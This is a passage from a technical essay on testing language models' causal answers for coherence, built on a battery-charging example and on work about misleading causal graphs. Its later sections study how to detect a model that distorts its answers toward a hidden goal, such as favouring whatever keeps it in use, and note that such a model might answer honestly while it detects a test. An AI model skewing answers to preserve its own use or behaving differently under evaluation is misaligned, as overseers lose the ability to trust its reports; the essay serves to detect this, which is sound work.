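| Capacity affects charging | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0 |
| Unseen confounder, most favourable to slow charging | 0.726 | 0.102 | 0.624 |
| Unseen confounder, most favourable to fast charging | 0.408 | 0.784 | −0.376 |

Every row matches the laboratory's table exactly. A model that links all three variables and assumes no hidden variables can imply only one of the first three benefits, whichever way its arrows point. If the model includes a hidden confounder, it can imply any benefit between the last two.

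The extremes require absurd assumptions. For the benefit to be 0.624, every fast-charged battery would have to have lasted with slow charging, and no slow-charged battery could have lasted with fast charging. But a model can distort the effect substantially with weaker assumptions. One example is the model that raises P(kept | do(fast)) from 0.454 to 0.60. Of the batteries that the technicians fast-charged, 51 lasted, so another 249 must come from the 341 that they slow-charged. The model must therefore imply that 73% of the slow-charged batteries would have lasted with fast charging, perhaps because the technicians had used fast charging mainly for batteries from a hot storeroom. No record contradicts this, since nobody fast-charged those batteries. There is also no residual, because the effect isn't identifiable under the model's graph, so no formula gives a value for it.

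An honest model may also allow for a hidden confounder, and often there is one. But the possibility of a confounder doesn't justify an answer of 0.60 without some reason to think that the confounder works in favour of fast charging, and by how much.

### How large a false correlation can get

So far the model's variables have been fixed. Choosing which variables to add provides another way to mislead, which Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020) analyse in *Cheating with Models*. They imagine an analyst who wants to persuade a lay audience that two quantities are strongly correlated. He can't tamper with the data, but he decides which other variables to include and how to draw the arrows. He then estimates each variable's equation by ordinary regression and uses the fitted equations to calculate the correlation between the two quantities.

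Eliaz and colleagues require only that the fitted model reproduce each variable's own distribution. Even an unsophisticated audience would notice if an economic model predicted wild inflation when actual inflation had been stable, but checking how variables move together is harder.

The main example is a drug company that wants to show that a higher dose of a new drug improves ten-year survival. Nobody has ten years of data, so the company assumes the graph dose → biomarker → survival and estimates the correlation between dose and survival by multiplying two correlations it can measure, dose with biomarker and biomarker with survival. If dose and survival are actually uncorrelated, a biomarker that closely follows the dose can't also closely follow survival, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1. The false correlation is therefore at most 0.5, which occurs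 when both measured correlations are about 0.71.

The theorem extends this to a graph with n variables in total, where r is the true correlation between the two that matter:

largest false correlation = (cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1)))^(n − 1)

Geometrically, a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two variables, each pictured as a vector of length 1. The analyst can't change that angle, but he can place other variables at equal steps along the way, and the chain's correlation is the product of the cosines of the steps. For uncorrelated variables, which are 90° apart, one intermediate variable gives two steps of 45° and a false correlation of 0.5. Two give 0.65, three give 0.73 and eight give 0.87. A single intermediate variable can also turn a true correlation of −0.5 into an apparent +0.25. With enough variables, the false correlation gets as close to 1 as the analyst likes, whatever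 the true correlation is.

The theorem describes the worst case, but Eliaz and colleagues came close to it with real data from the World Health Organization. Across countries, the correlation between urban population and deaths from liver cancer is 0.05. With coal consumption as the intermediate variable, the estimate rises to 0.43, close to the formula's maximum of 0.525. The graph also implies a believable mechanism, in which cities burn coal and coal causes cancer. In *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), a longer version of the paper, they also varied the number of variables the analyst could choose from. The false correlation stayed modest with ten candidates but approached one half with hundreds.

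The theorem assumes normally distributed variables, or equivalently an analyst who fits linear equations. For evenly split yes/no variables, Eliaz and colleagues have a result only for chains. There the false correlation can't exceed e^(r − 1), where r is the true correlation. This limit is still large when the true correlation is zero, at about 0.37.

These chains are easier to refute than the reversed battery arrow. The drug company's graph implies that once we know the biomarker, knowing the dose doesn't help predict survival, and data on all three variables from the same patients would show that this is false. The trick works only while no such data exist, which is usually the case for an untried action. A tester may then have to rely on a chain such as pulsed charging → cell temperature → capacity. The tester should therefore choose the intermediate variable rather than accept one from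 the model.

### Errors that cancel out on average

A false graph can still produce forecasts that are right on average. Spiegler analysed the case where someone fits a wrong graph to accurate long-run data, observes one variable and forecasts another. This holds under every possible distribution if and only if the graph is *perfect*, meaning it has no v-colliders.

A v-collider in a forecaster's graph can bias its forecasts if the collider's two causes are actually correlated. For example, suppose two inspectors each pass half of all batteries and always agree. The factory ships a battery if at least one inspector passes it, and a shipped battery sells if the second inspector passed it, so half of all batteries sell. A forecaster whose graph has no link between the inspectors treats their verdicts as independent. On seeing a shipped battery, this forecaster thinks that either inspector alone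 or both may have passed it, and puts the chance that the second one did at 2/3. Since the factory ships half of the batteries, the forecasts average 1/3 across all batteries, while the true figure is 1/2.

Both battery graphs are perfect, so the reversed arrow causes no such error. The false graph's figures average 0.682 × 0.598 + 0.318 × 0.321 = 0.510, which is the share of batteries that lasted. As long as the technicians go on choosing as before, a laboratory that compares the model's forecasts with the results will find nothing wrong. It will discover the error only once it orders slow charging for every battery and 53% last instead of the predicted 60%. Spiegler also notes that perfect graphs are the ones in which observational data can't settle the direction of any arrow, so a liar who uses only perfect graphs will pass both kinds of test.

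Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, show how two false graphs can use the same accurate data to support opposite policies. A country must choose between a hawkish and a dovish policy towards a hostile regime. In truth the policy makes no difference, and the regime falls half the time. The records also show how strong nationalism was in the rival country, and it was strong only when the policy was hawkish and the regime survived. If past policy was hawkish half the time, fitting each graph to the records gives these chances that the regime falls:

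| Graph | Hawkish policy | Dovish policy | Average under past policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (policy has no effect) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Policy → nationalism → regime's survival | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Policy → regime's survival ← nationalism | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The chain makes the dovish policy look better, because nationalism tends to accompany both hawkish policy and the regime's survival. The other graph treats nationalism as an outside circumstance. In the records, the regime always fell when a hawkish policy coincided with weak nationalism, and nationalism was weak 75% of the time. This graph therefore predicts that hawkish policy will bring down the regime 75% of the time, even though hawkish policies tend to coincide with strong nationalism. It contains a v-collider and gives the wrong average rate of regime collapse, so someone could reject it by counting how often regimes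 had fallen, while the chain would pass that test.

Eliaz and Spiegler point out that the data each graph relies on refute the other. The chain relies on a correlation between policy and nationalism, which shouldn't exist under the rival graph. The rival relies on survival varying with policy at a given level of nationalism, which shouldn't happen under the chain. A tester can apply the same check by asking a model for the probabilities that a competing graph would need. However, the method fails if the two accounts use different third variables, and it can't distinguish the two battery graphs, which agree on every observational probability.

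A false arrow may also be harmless. Spiegler (2021), in *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality*, considers a forecaster who thinks employment independently drives inflation, when in fact inflation drives employment. In his model, actual inflation is money growth plus noise, so the best forecast is money growth. If employment responds to all inflation, and the noise in employment is as large as the noise in inflation, the forecaster predicts only half the right figure. If employment responds only to *unexpected* inflation, the forecast is exactly right. Employment then depends on nothing the forecaster could have foreseen, so treating it as independent does no harm. A tester who finds a reversed arrow should therefore check whether correcting it would change the decision.

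### Fixing the graph in the question

The simplest defence is to fix the graph, as Potash does in the battery items. If a model still answers 0.598, that answer can't be justified by assuming a different graph. The model can then distort its answer only by changing the numbers, which the other checks may detect.

But the tester's graph may be wrong, and a correct answer based on it would then be a poor guide for the laboratory. It helps to ask the question twice, once with the tester's graph fixed and once with the model free to use its own. If the benefit of slow charging is 0.072 with the tester's graph and 0.277 with the model's, the difference of 0.205 comes from the model's claims about causes, and the laboratory knows which claims to investigate.

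Controlling the arrows isn't enough to prevent distortion if the model still selects the variables. The analyst in Eliaz and colleagues' theorem chooses both the variables and the arrows. They also consider an analyst who chooses only the variables and lets a standard procedure, the Chow–Liu algorithm, draw the graph from the data. If this analyst picks the variables that give the largest false correlation, the algorithm draws the same misleading chain.

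### Dates and trials

If every relevant variable is recorded with a date, a model can't misrepresent the causal structure and stay consistent. Adjusting for everything that came before the treatment then gives the right effect, provided that every combination of values occurs in the data. For the batteries, this adjustment leaves only 0.072.

Dates can be unclear, though. Suppose the two groups in the table were batteries graded "good" and "poor", with the same counts. The technicians may have charged the good batteries slowly, or slow charging may have kept them good. The benefit is 0.072 in one case and 0.277 in the other, and a model can use either figure unless the laboratory knows when it graded the batteries. Dates also can't rule out an unseen confounder such as the storeroom, because it came before the charging in any case.

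A randomised trial can expose both distortions, since a coin flip depends on neither the line nor the storeroom. The number of batteries needed depends on the size of the distortion. If the true benefit is 0.072, a trial with about 93 batteries per protocol has an 80% chance of rejecting a claimed benefit of 0.277 at the usual 5% level. To have the same chance of showing that a benefit of 0.072 is not zero, the laboratory would need about 750 per protocol. Small trials can therefore detect gross distortions, but much larger ones are needed when two options are close. Trials also cover only the actions that someone has tried, and a model's structural distortions could be limited to untried actions.

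### One mechanism, many questions

A causal claim has consequences beyond the effect that the model distorts, and the tester can ask about those too. If charging affected the production line, it should also affect whatever the line determines, such as the battery's serial number and date of manufacture. A model that reversed the arrow for one answer is unlikely to predict that slow charging changes the date of manufacture.

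An unseen confounder also has consequences once it is specified in the model. The earlier claim was that 73% of the slow-charged batteries would have lasted with fast charging. If they had lasted at the rates recorded for fast-charged batteries from the same lines, only 52% would have. The storeroom must account for the other 21 percentage points. Its contribution on each line is the effect of cool storage on a fast-charged battery's chance of lasting, multiplied by the difference between the share of slow-charged batteries kept in cool storage and the share of fast-charged ones. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.21 on at least one line.

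The tester can now ask, in separate conversations, how much cool storage helps a battery to last. Suppose the model's answer is 5 percentage points, whatever the charging protocol. Then the storeroom could raise P(kept | do(fast)) from 0.454 to 0.488 at most, well short of 0.60. It could reduce the benefit of slow charging by no more than 0.05, so slow charging would still be better. To keep one false answer about charging consistent, the model would have to distort many answers about storage, such as how it affects other kinds of battery, and people may be able to check some of these against published experiments.

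The causal relation inferred between two variables can also depend on which other variables are included. Faller and colleagues give an example with the PC algorithm, a standard method for learning graphs from data. The algorithm draws an arrow from X to Y when they add one third variable, and from Y to X when they add a different one. At least one of the graphs is wrong, because X affects Y in the first and has no effect on it in the second. A tester could likewise ask a language model about charging and capacity alongside many different third variables. Following Karl Popper, Faller and colleagues argue that passing such tests is stronger evidence when the graphs imply strong claims that could have failed.

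Repeated questions work less well against a model that distorts its whole account of battery storage in the same direction. This takes more false answers, but they can all be consistent with each other. Repeated questions also fail if the model cites a confounder without identifying it, because the tester can't ask about an unnamed factor. However, the tester doesn't have to accept a precise figure. Unless the model justifies the factor's direction and size, its graph supports only the full range from −0.376 to 0.624, which gives no reason to prefer either protocol.

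## Telling distortion from ordinary causal error

A model that distorts its answers can still pass every causal check, and ordinary causal errors can make an honest model fail one. On the 500 batteries, a model that confuses observing with intervening can have the same residual, 0.29, as one that distorts its answers to favour slow charging. Detecting distortion this way therefore requires knowing what ordinary causal errors look like and how common they are.

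### The marks of an honest mistake

Honest models can be causally incoherent for at least four reasons:

| Cause | Pattern in the residuals | What removes or reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing observing with intervening | The direct answer is at or near the observational rate | Data in which the confounding runs the other way |
| A wrong graph | The same residual in every wording, and in every question that involves the wrong arrow | Computing the implied answer from the model's own graph |
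| Ambiguous wording | Answers fall into two groups, one for each reading | Stating who intervenes and how |
| Approximation error | Residuals scatter and grow with the difficulty of the question | Averaging over wordings, in part |

Confusion is the easiest to recognise, because a tester can calculate the wrong answers in advance. On the 500-battery item, a confused model gives the observational rates of 0.598 for slow charging and 0.321 for fast, with residuals of +0.29 and −0.57. On the 300-battery item, both observational rates are too high, so the residuals are +0.30 and +0.46. A model that favours slow charging in its answers would have to raise one answer and lower the other on both items.

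The two errors that Potash found matched the observational rates to the last digit. This suggests that the model confused observational rates with interventional ones, since distortion aimed only at a higher figure need not have stopped there. The match doesn't prove it, because a model could disguise deliberate steering by giving the observational rate, which looks like a mistake, and for the 500 batteries that rate happens to favour slow charging.

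A model that handles interventions correctly can still produce the same number if it has the wrong graph, as happened with the reversed arrow between charging and production line. Stating the right graph in the prompt should correct that model's answer but not change the answer of a model that mishandles interventions.

Approximation error doesn't always average out to zero. On the HoVer items that describe the evidence in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were on average 0.32 log-odds below its implied ones, while DeepSeek V4-Pro's were 0.19 above. The questions were about invented people and companies, so there was no obvious reason for either model to skew its answers. A consistent error in one direction is therefore not by itself a sign of steering.

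### How people answer the same questions

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, put questions of this kind to 50 students. They gave the students a diagram of how five substances in the blood affect each other, along with records of 20 chimpanzees, ten with raised levels of all five substances and ten with normal levels. In one version of the diagram, a common cause raises both histamine and (through another substance) sonin, but histamine has no effect on sonin.

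The students then imagined 20 new chimpanzees and estimated how many would have raised sonin. If a doctor *finds* raised histamine in all of them, the correct answer is 20. If a doctor *injects* them all with something that raises histamine, the correct answer is 10, because the injection leaves the common cause at its usual rate of one half. The students' average answers were 17.4 and 8.5. They can't have copied the lower figure from the records, where every animal with raised histamine also had raised sonin. Other students saw a diagram in which histamine does affect sonin, which makes the correct answer 20 in both cases. Their average answers were 17.4 and 17.7.

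Three more experiments, with 112 students, used noisier data and varied how common and how strong the shared cause was. People's answers generally moved in the right direction, so they were using the numbers as well as the diagram.

Their mistakes had a pattern too. When two effects merely share a cause, it makes no difference to one of them whether someone forces the other up or down. The students' answers did differ, and usually in the direction of the observed rates:

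| Data | Difference in answers, observed high vs low | Difference in answers, forced high vs low (should be 0) | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 25% |
| Experiment 2 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Experiment 3, common infection | 16.1 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Experiment 3, rare infection | 11.1 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Experiment 4, cause acts weakly on the effect in question | 6.5 | 1.4 | 22% |
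| Experiment 4, cause acts strongly on it | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0% |

In five of the six rows the share is close to a quarter, which is what we would see if about one student in four had answered the observational question by mistake. Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some did, but they also mention other explanations. Some students thought that lowering a normal level might push other substances below normal, and unsure people may give answers closer to the middle of the scale. We also can't tell from the averages whether a few students were thoroughly confused or many were slightly confused. In Experiment 4, the effect of forcing a value up or down was small enough to be due to chance.

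The wording of the question also matters. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, told 78 students that component A of a rocketship causes component B to operate. When asked to suppose that B "were not operating", 68% thought that A would still operate, compared with 89% when asked to suppose that B "were prevented from operating". The other 32% in the vaguer version weren't necessarily confused, since B might be idle because A has failed. Explicit prevention also raised the share in two of their other scenarios, but the increases weren't statistically significant.

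The wording of the causal relation made a larger difference. In an experiment with 238 students, 79% thought A would still have occurred without B when told "A causes B", but only 36% thought A would still be true without B when told "if A then B". *Do We "Do"?*, a 2005 follow-up by the same researchers, used causes that work only most of the time. According to Waldmann and Hagmayer, people were more likely to conclude that A had happened when someone had prevented B than when B was just absent.

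The order of the questions can also change the answer. Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado (2013), in *Back on track*, found that people were more likely to revise their beliefs about an event's causes if they were asked about those causes. Most people who were asked about the event's effects first did not revise their beliefs about its causes. Testers can keep earlier questions from affecting a language model's later answers by asking each question in a separate conversation.

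### Hardly any model is exactly coherent

As a baseline, language models are almost never exactly coherent. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, examined 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate how likely the model is to treat a statement as true, false or neither, instead of asking the model for probabilities. They applied the probes to two statements, P and x, and to the conditional "Given x, P", which gives nine numbers for each pair.

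A single probability distribution can produce those nine numbers only if they satisfy four inequalities. One is that the conditional can't be true more often than P. In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues use, a conditional is neither true nor false when its condition is false. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four.

But most of the violations were small. The typical change needed to reach the nearest coherent set of numbers was 1.5 percentage points per number for statements about city locations, 5.2 for statements about what drugs treat, and 6.2 for word definitions. Near 50%, a change of 6 points is about 0.25 log-odds, not far below the 0.29 residual in the battery example. The comparison is rough because the first figure averages over nine numbers and the second is a single gap.

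Some of this incoherence may come from the probes, though one simpler kind of probe gave larger departures. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the statements involved an intervention. Newer models do better when asked directly. Half of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers on Potash's hidden-variable items were within 0.3 percentage points of the implied ones. But a rule that treated any violation as suspicious would have flagged at least 99.79% of the pairs Dies and colleagues measured, so a useful check has to account for the size and direction of the violations.

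### Following the stake

People sometimes confuse observing with intervening when it suits them. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), participants tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could, after hearing that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Someone who deliberately speeds up has intervened on their speed, so it is no longer good evidence about their intelligence. Participants still treated their own effort as an observation when this supported a flattering diagnosis, but only if the feedback on their speed was vague. So an answer that matches the observational rate could still reflect distortion, because the confusion behind it may be motivated.

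The experimenters could study this because they changed what speed meant and kept the task the same. The same method works on a model. Keep the battery table, the graph and the question fixed, and change only which protocol serves the suspected goal. Suppose we suspect that a model favours whatever keeps it in use. One version of the prompt mentions that the laboratory will go on using the model if it adopts slow charging, and the other mentions the same about fast charging. Half the difference between the two residuals for P(kept | do(slow)) is the model's *lean* towards its goal:

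| Model | Residual when slow charging serves the goal | Residual when fast charging serves it | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused, no distortion | +0.29 | +0.29 | 0 |
| Distorted, otherwise accurate | +0.29 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| Confused and slightly distorted | +0.39 | +0.19 | 0.10 |

Any mistake that doesn't depend on the stake cancels out, even if nobody knows what caused it. But the stake must not be evidence about batteries. If the prompt said a maker of slow chargers had paid for the study, an honest model would have a reason to change its answer.

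A lean could still come from mere association. A model might give a higher figure to whatever the prompt connects with something good, regardless of what the figure brings about. We can separate this from steering by also reversing the laboratory's decision rule. Suppose the laboratory needs worn-out batteries for a recycling trial, and will adopt the protocol with the *lower* predicted share. A model that wants slow charging must then lower its answer:

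| Protocol that serves the goal | Laboratory adopts the higher figure | Laboratory adopts the lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Raise P(kept \| do(slow)) | Lower it |
| Fast | Lower it | Raise it |

A model that works by association would raise the answer in both columns of the top row. Only outcome-directed distortion should produce the pattern shown in the whole table.

We can run this test without a residual by comparing the direct answers alone, because the correct answer is the same in every version of the prompt. This comparison detects distortion even when a model shifts all its related answers to match, which would keep the residual at zero. It also doesn't require a causal graph, as long as we are confident that the stake doesn't affect the batteries.

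Residuals are more useful for questions from real use, which a tester can't rewrite and whose true answers nobody knows. The tester can predict which way the suspected goal would push each answer, then check whether the residuals have the predicted signs. This is weaker evidence, because differences between the questions no longer cancel. If healthier or richer people also tend to choose the actions that serve the goal, a model that simply mistakes correlation for causation will overrate those actions too. The tester should therefore include plenty of questions where confounding pushes the answer against the goal.

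In both versions of the test, the tester has to guess the model's goal. If that goal is one that the tester never varied, the distortion will look like a constant error. A model that detects the test can also give undistorted answers until the test is over.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a tester wants a 90% chance of detecting a lean of 0.1 log-odds, with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of residuals needed is

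n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × noise² / lean²

where noise is the standard deviation of a single residual. With a noise of 0.16, which Potash measured for GPT-6.1 Sol, that is about 22 residuals. With Grok 4.7's noise of 0.51, it is about 223. Both noise levels come from the hidden-variable items, not from causal ones.

The formula leaves out persistent differences between items, which had a standard deviation of 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Grok. If the tester uses each item once, these differences raise the requirement to about 28 and 257. If each item appears with both stakes, the differences cancel, and 11 and 112 items are enough. Each item then gives two residuals, so at five questions per residual, the test takes 110 questions for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1,120 for Grok.

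Noise on causal items could be much lower or much higher. With a full count table, most models' residuals averaged 0.002 or less, so a lean of 0.1 would be detectable after a few items. If a causal question gives no counts and the model has to supply the probabilities, the noise might exceed 0.51.

The test should compare the average residual with its value under the opposite stake, not with zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini have average residuals of +0.14 and −0.11 even when they have no stake in the answer, so with enough items, a test against zero would wrongly flag both for distortion.

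The test detects consistent distortion better than occasional distortion. If a model distorts one answer in a hundred by 1.0 log-odds, its average lean is only 0.01. Detecting that would take about 2,200 residuals at the lower noise level and 22,000 at the higher one, even though the few distorted answers might be the only ones that matter. When the test does find a lean, it doesn't identify which answers were distorted.

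### A fair comparison of the two kinds of check

In the missing comparison of causal and probability checks, the choice of honest models matters as much as giving both checks the same false-alarm rate and number of questions. If the honest models never make causal mistakes, the causal check will look better than it would in use.

In the earlier example, where honest models' residuals had a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 0.39 caught 84% of the larger distortions and 30% of the smaller ones. Suppose that a quarter of the honest models confuse observing with intervening, as perhaps a quarter of the students did. Their residuals on the 500 batteries centre on 0.29 for slow charging. To keep false alarms at 5%, the threshold has to rise to 0.49, and the check catches only 69% of the larger distortions and 16% of the smaller ones.

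Ordinary causal errors can weaken the causal check without weakening the probability check, because a model that makes them can still give answers about imposed charging that agree with each other, in which case the probability check does not flag them. How much this matters depends on the models. In Potash's main wording, only 2 of 70 answers to interventional questions contained errors of this kind, and at that rate the threshold would barely change, to about 0.41.

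An experiment could go like this:

1. Make several copies of one model. Give some a goal that slow charging serves, some a goal that fast charging serves, and the rest a goal that has nothing to do with batteries.
2. Ask every copy the battery questions in a setting where the answers affect nothing, to confirm that the copies still know the right figures.
3. Give all the copies the same mixture of clear and ambiguous wordings, stated and unstated graphs, and counts and verbal descriptions, so that honest mistakes occur.
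4. Put the questions for both checks to every copy, with a decision at stake.
5. Set each check's threshold on the copies with the unrelated goal, then count how many distorted answers each check flags.

The experimenters could plant the goal through instructions, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* did with its biases, or through training. Instructions take less work, but a model told to distort its answers may do so differently from one that learned to. Training is more realistic but might also damage the model's causal reasoning, which would add residuals that have nothing to do with the goal. The honest copies therefore need the same amount of training towards an unrelated goal to be a fair comparison.

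Setting the thresholds takes a lot of data. If a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms is set from only 100 honest results, its actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, a range wide enough for luck to decide the contest. With 1,000 results, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

Fewer distorted answers are needed, because both checks can examine the same ones. Suppose 30% of distortions set off only the causal check and 10% set off only the probability check. About 82 distorted answers would then give a 90% chance of showing that the causal check is better, again with a one-sided test at the 5% level. They should come from 82 different items, because asking about the same batteries 82 times would mostly repeat the same mistakes.
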